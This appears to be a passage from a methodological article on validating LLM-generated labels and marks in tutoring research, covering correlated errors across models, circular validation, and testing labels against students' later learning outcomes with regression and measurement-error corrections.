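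The nine models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey sampling, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), converts the number of models, k, and their average correlation, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes. Here it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. People also disagreed on many of the items, which makes their majority view a doubtful answer key. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

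Better models may share more errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give a third, but a higher rate is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

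### Circular validation

Circular validation means checking one model's output against another model's and treating their agreement as evidence that the output is correct. If both models mislabel "Can I tell you why we flip the sign?" as a request to the student, the wrong label passes the check because they agree.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. An education company that tests a cheap model against an expensive one should therefore expect the test to overstate the cheap model's accuracy.

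The circularity is less obvious when a model drafted the reference labels, or when people saw its suggestions before choosing their own, as in the experiment where GPT-4 scored better against labels it had influenced. A paper may then describe the reference set as human even though part of the agreement is between the model and its own output.

### Three models diagnose the same mistakes

The most direct evidence on tutoring comes from Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*. They used transcripts from Third Space Learning, an online maths tutoring company, and asked why a student had given a wrong answer or no answer. The codebook has five "failure modes" and a sixth label for cases that nobody can diagnose from the transcript. Raters check the labels in the order below and choose the first that fits.

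| Label | Meaning | Segments in the human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The student expresses uncertainty or reports a technical problem | 14 |
| Misattribution | The student uses numbers or context from another problem | 8 |
| Operator selection | The student picks the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing | 6 |
| Conceptual gap | The student's reasoning shows a wrong mathematical idea, such as 0 × n = n | 45 |
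| Procedural slip | The student has the right method but makes a mistake in carrying it out | 6 |
| Not applicable | The transcript holds too little information for a diagnosis | 21 |

The team chose 100 segments, including extra cases that a model had initially labelled as conceptual gaps, procedural slips or wrong operations, because these are hard to tell apart. Two researchers who knew the codebook well labelled the segments independently. They disagreed on 29, giving a kappa of 0.588, and resolved these disagreements without seeing the labels from the models being tested.

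GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then labelled the same segments. Each model received the codebook, 17 worked examples and the dialogue up to the student's answer. It labelled every segment three times, and the majority label was used. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.755 to 0.781. Against the human reference, kappa was 0.597 for Gemini, 0.559 for Claude and 0.524 for GPT. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.568, below Gemini alone. These figures have margins of roughly 0.12 either way, so they are weak evidence for ranking the models, but the models agreed much more with one another than with the human reference.

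The models shared a bias towards "conceptual gap", which was their most common mistake for every other label in the reference. The three models gave the six procedural slips 18 labels in total, of which 11 were "conceptual gap" and only 4 were correct. A tutor who acts on a mistaken "conceptual gap" label may reteach an idea the student already understands. One tutor the team interviewed feared that repeated corrections of this kind would lead students to conclude they were bad at maths.

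The models also withheld a diagnosis less often than the human reference did, using "not applicable" for 9% to 10% of segments, compared with 21% in the reference. In one segment, a student stated two division facts correctly and then became inaudible before giving an answer. The human reference recorded no diagnosis, but all three models labeled the segment "conceptual gap".

The codebook may have contributed to this. It lists "conceptual gap" before both "procedural slip" and "not applicable", so a model that accepts weak evidence of a conceptual gap never reaches the other two. The order can't explain every error, because the models also mislabelled misattribution and wrong operations as conceptual gaps, and those labels come before "conceptual gap" in the list. But all three models had the same instructions and examples, so some of the shared error may come from the prompt rather than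 from similar training. Putting "not applicable" first and rerunning the models would be an easy way to test the effect of order.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also could not determine from its data which of several possible causes explained the errors that LLMs shared with another kind of automated judge. These causes include overly literal reading, conventions that the raters never wrote down, shared training and a reluctance to award top marks.

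With only six procedural slips and six wrong operations in the sample, a few different segments could change the error rates for those labels a lot. All the transcripts came from one platform, and because hard cases were selected deliberately, the kappas don't describe an ordinary month of tutoring. The two raters initially disagreed with each other about as much as the models disagreed with the final reference.

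### Whether the models saw something the raters missed

Another possible explanation is that the three models, which agreed at 0.77, applied the codebook more consistently than the two people, who agreed at 0.588, and that some of the reference labels are wrong. Adjudicated labels should be easier to match than one rater's first labels, so the models probably did somewhat worse than a person would have, but the difference is hard to judge from 100 segments. A stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash at its highest reasoning setting, reached 0.594 agreement with the reference labels. This doesn't show whether the models or the reference labels were wrong, because a model that was right where the raters were wrong would not agree more with the reference labels either.

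This interpretation is least plausible for the inaudible answers, because the transcript doesn't contain them and a model can only guess. It is more plausible for distinguishing a slip from a gap, where the raters also had to infer what the student was thinking.

New experts could relabel the segments where all three models contradict the reference, with other segments mixed in and both labels hidden. If the experts mostly agreed with the models, the reference would be wrong. They might share the original raters' habits, though, so evidence from outside the transcript would be better. The recording or the shared whiteboard may show what an inaudible student did. The student's next few problems would also help, because a student who slipped should usually get a similar problem right without help, while one with a conceptual gap should repeat the same kind of mistake.

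The same ambiguity affects the largest test on student writing. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On 63.4% of assignments, the three models all marked higher than the human or all marked lower, compared with 18.8% if their errors had been independent. Some of that excess could come from the human marks, since one overgenerous marker makes all three models look too harsh.

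The models' marks were also bunched together, which is harder to attribute to the human markers. At each university, every model's marks had only 46% to 83% of the spread of the human marks. Across the three universities, the models' marks averaged about 61 out of 100. The models gave nearly 12 points more than the human markers did to assignments that people had marked below 50, and nearly 12 fewer to first-class work. Averaging three marks that are all too close to the middle doesn't correct the error, and no ensemble reliably beat the best single model. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where their agreement with human markers was lowest.

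Models can also stay consistent as a task gets harder for people. Henkel, Vanacore and Roberts studied formative literacy assessment in *When Humans Can't Agree, Neither Can Machines* (2025). According to Cohn and colleagues' summary, the models remained highly consistent even as their agreement with people declined. Thomas and colleagues add that the models' explanations often departed from human reasoning in ambiguous cases, even when the scores agreed well. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) examined graduate students' writing in a second language and found that models agreed with each other more than with people in nearly every comparison.

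### Models that check labels

Besides voting, a second model can verify the first model's labels. It is given the first model's label and reasons along with the codebook, and either keeps or changes the label. Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Annotation Orchestration* on 1,881 utterances from 30 online maths tutoring sessions, using GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each utterance as one of eleven tutor moves.

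Average kappa was 0.32 without verification. It rose to 0.64 when each model reviewed its own labels (self-verification) and to 0.44 when a different model reviewed them (cross-verification). Self-verification helped most with moves that depend on the tutor's intention, such as probing a student's thinking. The effect of cross-verification depended on which models were paired and which one did the checking. Gemini often improved Claude's labels, but the paper describes Claude's checks of GPT-5 as harmful in one passage and helpful in another, so the paper is a poor guide to choosing a pair.

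The reference set in this experiment was partly circular because Gemini, one of the models being tested, helped label it. Gemini and one researcher each labelled every utterance. A second person reviewed only the 501 utterances on which they disagreed, choosing between the two labels without knowing which was Gemini's, and chose Gemini's 53% of the time. Any mistake that Gemini and the first researcher shared therefore stayed in the reference set. Ahtisham and colleagues reply that Gemini did not do much better than the other models as an annotator, but it had the highest average after self-verification, 0.77, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.

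The low starting point is also odd. By the paper's own counts, Gemini's labels from the building of the reference match about 88% of it. Yet the three models averaged only 0.32 in the test, and the paper reports no clear winner among them. The first pass in the test was probably well below what Gemini could do, and some of the gain from self-verification may have come from making up for a weak set-up. A team copying the method should compare it with a better first prompt, on labels that no model helped to make.

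A model that rereads the codebook can correct a hasty label, but it is less likely to correct a misreading of the codebook, because it brings the same misreading to the review. Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), an older model, GPT-4.1, answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

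### Using disagreement to choose cases for review

There are still good reasons to run several models. In Corsi and colleagues' project, the best marker differed between universities, but the average of the three did about as well as the best one everywhere. A university could therefore avoid a bad choice without knowing in advance which model suited its students. A panel can also reduce the effect of one model's quirks, such as a strong bias toward the answer shown first. Testing whether ensembles also forecast pupils' gains better requires outcome data.

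A second model is most useful where it disagrees with the first. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Where at least one model disagreed, the majority answer was right only 63.1% of the time. People who reviewed only the split items would therefore see about 90% of the panel's errors, but they would have to read 68% of the items and would miss the 29 errors on which all nine models agreed.

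Routing works best when the second model is accurate and makes different mistakes from the first. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model's agreement was a fairly good sign that an answer to an exam question was correct when that model had seven or eight billion parameters, but a poor sign when it was much smaller. The second model was always the more accurate of the two in these comparisons, so the method makes most sense when the better model is too expensive to label everything.

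Reviewing only the segments where models disagree works badly when the models share a bias. Cohn and colleagues' kappas imply that the three models disagreed on at most about a quarter of the 100 segments, while the majority label differed from the reference on roughly 30. Even if the majority label had been wrong in every disagreement, reviewing only those segments would have missed some errors, including the one where all three models diagnosed a student who was inaudible.

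Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without human labels. The company could ask each model, separately, whether each of two opposite statements is true of a turn: "the tutor asks the student to explain" and "the tutor does not ask the student to explain." A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, and two models that do so on the same turn share an error. But the check misses errors where a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Suppose two models both accept the false statement for 10 turns in 100 and also both accept the true one for 6 of those. The check finds those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, which look the same as correct agreement. Models that pass the check may therefore still share errors.

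Agreement therefore can't guarantee that a label is correct, however many models take part. The company can send its tutors every turn on which two models disagree, but the tutors also need to check a random sample of the turns on which the models agree. Most of that sample should come from turns that neither model flagged, because any shared misses would be there.

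## How to test labels against learning outcomes

Models and reviewers can misread a transcript in the same way, but a test the student takes three weeks later doesn't depend on how anyone read the transcript. If the label "asks the student to explain" identifies something that helps students learn, students who get more of it should do better on that test than similar students who get less. The tutoring company can check this once it has linked its labels to students' results. Much of the work is making decisions before calculating anything.

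### Stating the prediction

The company first writes down which outcome the label should predict and in which direction. Asking students why a sign flips should mainly help them with unfamiliar problems, where they must choose a method, and may do little for their speed on routine sums. So the company predicts that students who get more requests to explain will score higher on unfamiliar problems.

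For some labels, it is not obvious whether they should predict better or worse outcomes. A student whom the model labels "confused" may be about to fail or may be working through something hard. The company should predict the direction before it sees the results, because afterwards it could explain either one. It should also decide in advance how small an association would be too small to matter, so that it can interpret a result close to zero.

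### Choosing a criterion

Outside measures closely tied to the tutoring tend to be narrow and noisy, while the broad measures that schools care about come late and are affected by many things besides tutoring.

| Criterion | Timing | Noise | Closeness to the construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched multiple-choice item | Same lesson | High for a single item, partly because people guess | Very close, though recognising a good answer is easier than producing one |
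| Next problem step | Seconds or minutes later | High for one step, much lower over hundreds | Close for a particular skill or confusion, but says little about lasting learning |
| Delayed post-test | Days or weeks later | Moderate, and lower for longer tests | Close if someone wrote it for the material that the tutor taught |
| Course exam | Weeks or months later | Often moderate | Broad, and affected by other teaching and private study |
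| Value-added measure | End of the school year or later | High for one teacher in one year | Distant, since one figure covers a whole year with a class |

Thomas and colleagues used the matched multiple-choice question about Aaron to compare an LLM's scores for trainees' written replies with a result that needed no human marking. Both kinds of answer came from the same training, so this is closer to comparing two measures of the same skill than to testing a prediction.

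A value-added measure estimates a teacher's contribution to pupils' test gains. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) tested LLM ratings of primary maths lessons against value-added measures that adjust for pupils' prior achievement, their classmates and other background variables. Each measure covers a teacher's whole year, but the LLMs rated only part of a lesson transcript, so even a very accurate rating would predict the measure weakly. Hardy and Kim compared the LLMs with realistic baselines, such as how well a teacher's years of experience or earlier value-added score predicted the same outcome. Without such baselines, a reader might dismiss a correlation that is about as high as anyone could expect.

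Students' scores on a criterion also need to vary. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) labelled how much help a chatbot gave 203 students on a university AI course, from a bare prompt to a complete solution. They used the three exams as criteria rather than the assignments, because exam scores varied more and students had no access to the chatbot during exams. Assignment marks averaged about 95%, and students could use the chatbot for assignments.

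### From turns to students

The labels describe turns, but the test gives one score per student, so the company has to combine each student's labels into one number. Suppose the 20,000 turns come from 200 students with 100 turns each, and 20 tutors taught ten students each. The average student has ten flagged turns. The sample size for comparing labels with test scores is at most 200, however many turns the model labelled.

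When students have different amounts of tutoring, a count of flags mixes the quality of the tutoring with its quantity. The share of turns flagged avoids this, but some moves are possible only at certain moments, such as after a student makes a maths error, so the share also depends on how often those moments arise. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) addresses this with two prompts. One has Gemini 2.5 Pro find the moments when a move would apply, and the other has it judge whether the tutor's response was effective. The share of opportunities that a tutor used well is a fairer measure, but it depends on how accurately the model finds those opportunities.

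The company also needs to know how reliable each student's figure is. It can calculate each student's share of flagged turns separately for odd- and even-numbered sessions, correlate the two shares across students and apply the Spearman–Brown formula. Suppose the resulting reliability is 0.60. A value that low would not be surprising, because with 100 turns and a true rate of 10%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. This split-half check doesn't detect consistent errors, such as the LLM always overlooking one tutor's favourite way of asking.

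### The regression

The company can then fit this model:

Y_ij = β₀ + β₁P_ij + β₂S_ij + β₃L_ij + u_j + e_ij

- Y_ij is the later test score of student i, who works with tutor j.
- P_ij is the student's score on a test taken before the tutoring began.
- S_ij is another variable known beforehand, such as school year. There may be several of these, each with its own coefficient.
- L_ij is the percentage of the student's tutor turns that have the label.
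- β₀ is the constant, and β₁, β₂ and β₃ show how much the predicted score changes when each variable rises by one unit.
- u_j is what tutor j's students have in common beyond these variables.
- e_ij is whatever remains.

If β₃ is 0.3, the model predicts that a student with 15% of turns flagged will score 3 points higher than a student with 5% flagged who has the same tutor, prior score and school year.

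The model includes u_j because the data are nested, with students grouped by tutor. Students who share a tutor tend to have similar results, just as turns from one tutor resemble each other. An ordinary regression treats all 200 students as independent, so its interval is usually too narrow.

Incremental prediction is how much the label, L, improves a forecast that already uses the other variables. To measure it, the company compares the model fitted with and without L. Lee and colleagues did this for each exam. Their baseline model used a student's earlier results and the number of messages of each kind the student had sent. The full model added the average level of help the student had received before that exam. They reported the change in R², the share of variation in scores that the model explains.

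Adding a variable to a model never lowers R² on the students used to fit it, even if the variable is random numbers. A stricter test predicts scores for students who were not used to fit the model. The company could divide its 20 tutors into five groups of four, fit both models on the students of 16 tutors, predict the scores of the other four tutors' students, and repeat until each group has been held out once. Splitting by student instead would put students of the same tutor in both the training and test data, and a model could then predict well just by capturing which tutors have strong students. Any tuning, including the choice between two versions of the labelling prompt, has to use only the training groups.

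The company should report how much the prediction error shrinks, with an interval from resampling whole tutors along with their students. With only 20 tutors, that interval will be rough.

Whether a model appears to predict outcomes well can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance*, Dong, Buchakjian-Tweedy and colleagues (2026) used the same course data as Lee and colleagues to forecast assignment marks from 14 features of students' chats. For the quarter of students with the lowest marks, the model that was most accurate overall had an average error of 7.30 points. That is better than guessing the median mark for everyone (8.07) but worse than guessing the mean (6.67). A few very poor marks pull the mean below the median, so it is closer to these students' marks. Neither baseline used students' earlier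 results, so the comparison can't show whether the chats improve on a forecast made from those results.

### Why real associations look small

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of label × reliability of criterion)

Suppose the true correlation between how often students are asked to explain and how much they learn is 0.30. If the label has a reliability of 0.60 and the test 0.85, the observed correlation will be about 0.30 × √(0.60 × 0.85), or 0.21. The share of variation explained falls by almost half, from 9% to under 5%. The formula assumes random errors. If the model makes more mistakes with weaker students, those errors can raise or lower the correlation, and correcting it requires an audited sample.

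A restricted range also lowers the correlation between a label and an outcome. More than 95% of the chatbot responses that Lee and colleagues labelled fell into the top two of five levels of help, so most students received much the same mixture. If a label's standard deviation among the students in a study is half that in the wider population, a correlation of 0.30 falls to about 0.16. The outcome can have a restricted range too. In Dong and colleagues' data, 160 of 175 students scored above 90, which left little variation for any label to predict.

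Small correlations need large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level, the number of students is about

n = 3 + (2.8/z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

This gives about 85 students for a correlation of 0.30 and about 170 for 0.21, so measurement error doubles the required sample. The nesting of students within tutors raises it further. If the company gives each tutor a single score and 10% of the variation in test results lies between tutors, it must multiply the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.10, or 1.9, for a total of about 320. The increase is smaller when the label varies among one tutor's students, but 200 students may well be too few.

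The predictive value a label adds to a baseline is harder to detect than a plain correlation. If the baseline explains 29% of the variation and the label raises this to 30%, a study needs about 550 students to detect the gain. Lee and colleagues had at most 173 for any exam. Detecting a difference between two labelling models is harder still. In Thomas and colleagues' tutor training, human scores for 88 trainees' open answers correlated at 0.42 with their multiple-choice scores. The 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.58, and both reported LLM correlations fall well inside it.

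### Predicting for the wrong reason

Good tutoring can be associated with low scores because struggling students often receive more help. Suppose half of the company's students started far behind. Their tutors ask them to explain in 14% of turns, and they average 55 on the later test. The other half are asked in 6% of turns and average 75. Even if students who are asked more often do better within each half, the correlation between requests and scores across all 200 students can easily be negative.

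Adjusting for the prior score removes much of this problem, but tutors also respond to things that no earlier test measured, such as a student having forgotten a method over the holidays. Also adjusting for the number of mistakes during the sessions can remove part of the benefit the company is looking for, because good tutoring may have prevented some mistakes.

Leakage is a different problem, where information about the outcome gets into the label. A tutor might say, "You got nine out of ten on the quiz." A model that rates this session may give it a higher score because of the quiz result, and the rating will then "predict" that result very well. Hindsight can also cause leakage, even when the transcript doesn't mention a grade. Whether a difficult minute looks like productive struggle may depend on whether the student solved the problem afterwards, so a model that reads the whole session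 has an unfair advantage over one that stops at that minute.

The company should therefore cut each transcript at a fixed point before the criterion is measured and remove any mention of marks. The same rule applies to numerical features. Dong and colleagues' features covered the whole semester, so some chats may have taken place after the assignments whose marks they were used to predict. The researchers call their study retrospective for this reason and recommend fixed cut-off dates in future work.

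A label may also predict later scores only because it tracks prior achievement. For example, strong students may give better explanations, and tutors may ask them for more. Including a prior test in the regression often doesn't solve this, because the test measures prior achievement imperfectly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice-cream sales and drownings, which are linked because both rise in hot weather. In simulated data, adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the link, but adjusting for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt left a spurious link in 92% of simulations.

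A prior test is also only a rough measure of what a student knows, so adjusting for it doesn't fully remove the influence of prior knowledge. Suppose a label correlates at 0.40 with prior knowledge, prior knowledge correlates at 0.70 with the later test, and the label has no other connection to that test. The label will then correlate with the later test at 0.28. Adjusting for a prior test with a reliability of 0.80 reduces this correlation to about 0.08, not to zero.

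A value of 0.08 would be statistically significant in a study of several thousand students but not in one of 200, and the company with the larger study might wrongly announce that its label adds to the forecast. Westfall and Yarkoni found that larger samples make this mistake more likely. In one of their scenarios with 3,000 people, the false positive rate should have been 5%, but it was 16% when the measures had a reliability of 0.80 and 48% when they had a reliability of 0.40.

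They recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error in the analysis. The company can also try a simpler check by leaving one old result, such as last year's maths exam, out of the regression and testing whether the label "predicts" it after adjusting for the prior score. This year's tutoring can't have affected last year's exam, so an association would mean that the label still reflects earlier achievement.

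### Telling confusion from frustration

None of these precautions helps if the model labels frustration as confusion, since both can predict low marks. The remedy is discriminant prediction, which means naming outcomes the label should predict and others it should not. Before looking at the data, the company might write down the following:

| Later outcome | Should confusion about signs predict it? | Should frustration predict it? |
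|---|---|---|
| Low mark on the unit test | Yes | Yes |
| Sign errors on the next similar problems | Yes, strongly | Weakly |
| Errors in an unrelated topic, such as reading graphs | Hardly | Perhaps, if the student has stopped trying |
| Ending the session early | Weakly | Yes, strongly |

The unit test doesn't help distinguish confusion from frustration, although most teams would choose it first as a criterion. Sign errors and early exits are more informative. If the "confusion" label predicts early exits but not sign errors, it is probably measuring frustration.

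The company should test the contrast directly by estimating how much more strongly the label predicts one outcome than the other, with an interval around the difference. One association can be statistically significant and the other not even when the two are almost the same size, so comparing their significance isn't enough. The contrast also depends on the company's theory of what each state leads to. Frustrated students may rush and drop minus signs, in which case the table is wrong about them.

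If confusion and frustration nearly always occur together, even a large dataset may not be enough to tell them apart. Cases where only one occurs are more useful, such as a student who is confused but calm, or one who knows the method but is frustrated by the tenth similar problem. Reviewers could look for such cases in a targeted audit and check which label the model gives each one.

### Skill tags and learning curves

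Labels on questions can be tested even more specifically. A skill tag records which skill a question requires, such as subtracting a negative number, which researchers call a knowledge component. If two questions really need the same skill, practice on one should help with the other, and a student who fails one should be more likely to fail the other.

A learning curve plots the error rate on a skill against the number of earlier chances to practise it. With a good tag, the curve should usually fall smoothly. If the tag mixes several skills, practice on one may not help with the next, and the curve can be flat or jagged. The additive factors model turns this idea into a forecast:

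log-odds of a correct answer = θ_i + Σ_k q_jk(β_k + γ_k T_ik)

Here θ_i is student i's general proficiency, and q_jk is 1 if question j is tagged with skill k and 0 if not. β_k is how easy skill k is at the start, γ_k is how fast students learn it, and T_ik is how many times student i has already practised it. Two sets of tags give different values of q and T, so researchers can fit the model with each set and compare how well it predicts answers to questions left out of the fitting. They leave out questions because tags should help predict a student's answers to new questions from their work on old ones.

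Researchers also compare LLM tags with experts' tags, but experts can overlook what beginners find hard. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) describes an expert's tags as a specification rather than the truth, and recommends checking tags against students' answers as well.

*KCluster* (2025) used a small language model, Phi-2, to estimate how much more likely one question became after another, and an algorithm then used these estimates to group related questions. On 630 questions from a graduate course, the resulting 114 tags gave a prediction error of 0.4227, compared with 0.4236 for the best expert tags and 0.4264 when every question had the same tag. The improvement over the expert tags is small, but the expert tags themselves improved on a single tag by only 0.0028. The paper reports that its improvement is statistically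 significant, but the test compares 50 random splits of data from the same 39 students, so it is weak evidence of how the tags would perform with new students. The tags also beat the experts' tags with the following year's class, which is stronger evidence in their favour.

*KCluster* also explained a flat learning curve. Students showed no improvement over ten attempts at questions the experts had tagged "apply evidence". *KCluster* split these questions into four skills, and on two of them errors fell almost to zero within four attempts, so an instructor could concentrate on the other two. This was the clearest success among 14 problem tags, so it may partly reflect lucky selection. A flat curve also doesn't prove that a tag is wrong. *Pattern-based Knowledge Component Extraction from Student Code Using Representation Learning* (2025) notes that such curves occur in skill modelling generally,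 because noise makes real progress hard to measure.

Asking a model directly for tags has worked less well. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components* (Wang, Lin and Koedinger, 2025), GPT-4o-mini tagged 646 questions from the same course. It produced 569 tags, often with slightly different wording for the same skill, while the experts had 101. The prediction error was 0.4285 with its tags and 0.4206 with the experts' tags. That gap is larger than the one in *KCluster* between the experts' tags and a single tag for every question. Merging tags with similar wording reduced the error to 0.4259. When nearly every question has its own tag, T rarely rises above zero, so the prediction model has little practice to learn from.

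Labels from newer models can predict students' answers better than experts' labels do, even when the two sets disagree. In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had several models label which misconceptions each of 26 questions about heat could reveal, then tested how well the labels predicted the answers of about 614 students. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-5's best labels reached an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.717 for the experts' labels, although GPT-5's agreement with the experts never exceeded an F1 of 0.49.

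This could mean that GPT-5's tags captured misconceptions the experts had missed. But with one prompt, tags from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, also predicted answers slightly better than the experts' tags (AUC 0.724), although the two sets barely matched (F1 about 0.2). The experts' tags may have been poor, or many different sets of tags may predict these answers about equally well. Shuffling the tags at random among the questions and refitting the model would help to distinguish these explanations by showing how much of the AUC depends on which tags go with which questions. GPT-5's best result was also the highest of dozens of combinations of model, prompt and confidence level, so it needs a test on new students. Zhang and colleagues say that better fit does not establish cognitive validity.

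A learning curve is weaker evidence when an LLM also marks the answers. In Duan, Kankaria and colleagues' *Using LLMs for Knowledge Component-level Correctness Labeling in Open-ended Coding Problems* (2026), LLMs judged whether students' first attempts at Java problems used each skill correctly. The resulting curves fitted the expected pattern better than curves that counted every skill in a failed program as a failure, which makes sense because a student can write a correct loop in a program that doesn't work. But the error rates came from the LLM's own judgements, and a marker that grew more lenient on later problems would produce a falling curve without any learning. This makes the independent human check important; it found a kappa of 0.74 on 80 programs. One version also used a student's last attempt, which a live tutoring system would not have, to choose which skills to judge in the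 first.

Students' accuracy can improve with practice even if the tags are wrong. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) analysed 366,127 attempts at exercises on Campus AI, their company's app, where an LLM writes the skills and the exercises. Accuracy rose from about 73% to 85% over 18 attempts at a skill. Students may have learned the skills, but they may also have got used to the app, and those doing badly may have stopped practising. A sharper test would be to check whether practice on one skill helps more with that skill than with the same student's other skills.

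### Null results and causes

The company's label may add nothing to the forecast for several reasons. The model may have labelled the wrong turns, or asking for explanations may not affect this particular test. The sample may have been too small, or the tutors too alike. The regression's control variables may also have removed the association. Lee and colleagues' baseline included the kinds of message students sent, and they had found that these varied with the help the chatbot had just given. If help affects learning partly by changing what students ask next, that baseline already accounts for part of its effect.

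Two checks can help the company interpret a null result. The first is to look at the interval around β₃. If it excludes every association large enough to matter, the null result is informative. If it runs from a serious harm to a large benefit, the study has hardly tested the label. The second is to have people label the same turns and see whether their labels predict test scores. If they do and the model's labels don't, the problem is probably the model's labeling. If neither set predicts scores, a better prompt is unlikely to help, and the company should look again at the construct, the criterion and the sample size.

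The coefficient β₃ compares students who got more requests to explain with students who got fewer, but nobody assigned those requests at random, so a positive value may not mean that the requests raised scores. Tutors who ask for explanations may also prepare better or notice mistakes sooner, and either could have raised the scores. *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (2026), from a project that links tutors' moves to learning, uses methods such as causal forests, which estimate how an effect differs between kinds of student or session. These methods can adjust for recorded differences, but the data rarely include traits such as a tutor's patience.

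How much this matters depends on how the company uses the label. To identify students who are likely to need extra sessions, it only needs a good forecast, whatever the reason behind it. But if it wants to train its tutors to ask for more explanations, it needs evidence that asking causes learning, and the most direct way to get that is a randomised trial.

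## What tests against learning outcomes have found

In 2025, Thomas and colleagues looked for an educational AI measure that had been shown to hold up outside its original setting and found none. Existing tests compare LLM labels and scores with outcomes ranging from a multiple-choice question in the same lesson to a year of pupils' test gains. The links are moderate for the outcomes closest to the lesson and disappear or turn negative for the most distant ones.

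### A matched question in the same lesson

In Thomas and colleagues' own test, 88 trainee tutors answered multiple-choice and open questions on the same skills. People scored the open answers, and so did GPT-4o and LearnLM, a Google model adapted for education. The three correlations come from the paper, and the intervals here are calculated from the number of trainees.

| Who scored the open answers | Correlation with multiple-choice scores | 95% interval |
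|---|---|---|
| People | 0.421 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.406 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| LearnLM | 0.477 | 0.30 to 0.62 |

None of the intervals includes zero, so each scorer's scores reflect something that the multiple-choice questions also measure. LearnLM's correlation is 0.056 higher than the human one, and Thomas and colleagues conclude that LLM scoring predicts about as well as human scoring.

Because the three scorers marked the same answers, a test of the 0.056 difference must account for the correlation between LearnLM's scores and the human scores, which the paper doesn't report. If that correlation is 0.80, the p-value for the difference is about 0.35. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if the correlation were about 0.96 or higher, which would make the two scorers nearly interchangeable. At a correlation of 0.80, a study would need about 780 trainees for an 80% chance of detecting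 a difference this small.

These results therefore don't support a ranking of the three scorers. It is reasonable to conclude that LearnLM predicts about as well as the human scores. On the same assumption, its true correlation could be anywhere from 0.06 below the human one to 0.17 above it. That conclusion is less reasonable for GPT-4o, whose true correlation could be as much as 0.14 below the human one, which would matter to a company choosing between the scorers.

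Even the human scores share only about 18% of their variance with the multiple-choice results. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the small number of questions and the difficulty of judging open answers lowered the correlation. But some of the correlation may not come from tutoring skill, because trainees who read carefully and write fluently would tend to do well on both kinds of question. Scores from a model that rewarded fluent writing would then correlate better with the multiple-choice results. Comparing the LLM scores with a simple predictor, such as answer length, would show how much the LLM scores add.

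### From training to real sessions

*AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, a later paper from the same research group (June 2026), used a more demanding outcome, what tutors did with real pupils. Eighty-six American undergraduates who taught maths online to middle-school pupils took up to six short lessons, each on one skill, such as praising effort or reacting to an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the tutors' open answers in training and then rated transcripts of their sessions. Across 405 pairings of training and session scores, a training score one standard deviation higher was associated with a session score 0.25 standard deviations higher.

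The results for single moves are less encouraging. Correlations between training and practice ranged from −0.02 for reacting to errors to 0.28 for giving praise. Two of the six correlations had p-values below 0.05 (0.029 and 0.030), but neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. Training raised scores most, by 25%, on reacting to errors, the move with the lowest correlation. On three other moves, tutors averaged at least 92% before the lesson, so their scores had little room to vary.

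The pooled figure of 0.25 is close to the top of the range for single moves, which is a little suspicious. The researchers' model accounted for differences between tutors, but the paper doesn't mention accounting for differences between moves. If some moves are easy both in training and in practice, the pooled association will be positive even if the better trainees are no better than the others at any particular move.

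Open answers predicted the session scores much better than multiple-choice answers did, and almost as well as both together. The researchers infer that producing a reply is closer to real tutoring than recognising one, which is plausible. But Gemini scored both the open answers and the sessions, while the training software marked the multiple-choice questions. If Gemini gives higher scores to a certain way of phrasing a question, tutors who use it will score higher on both the open answers and the sessions. The researchers could separate the two explanations by having people, or an unrelated model, rate a sample of the sessions.

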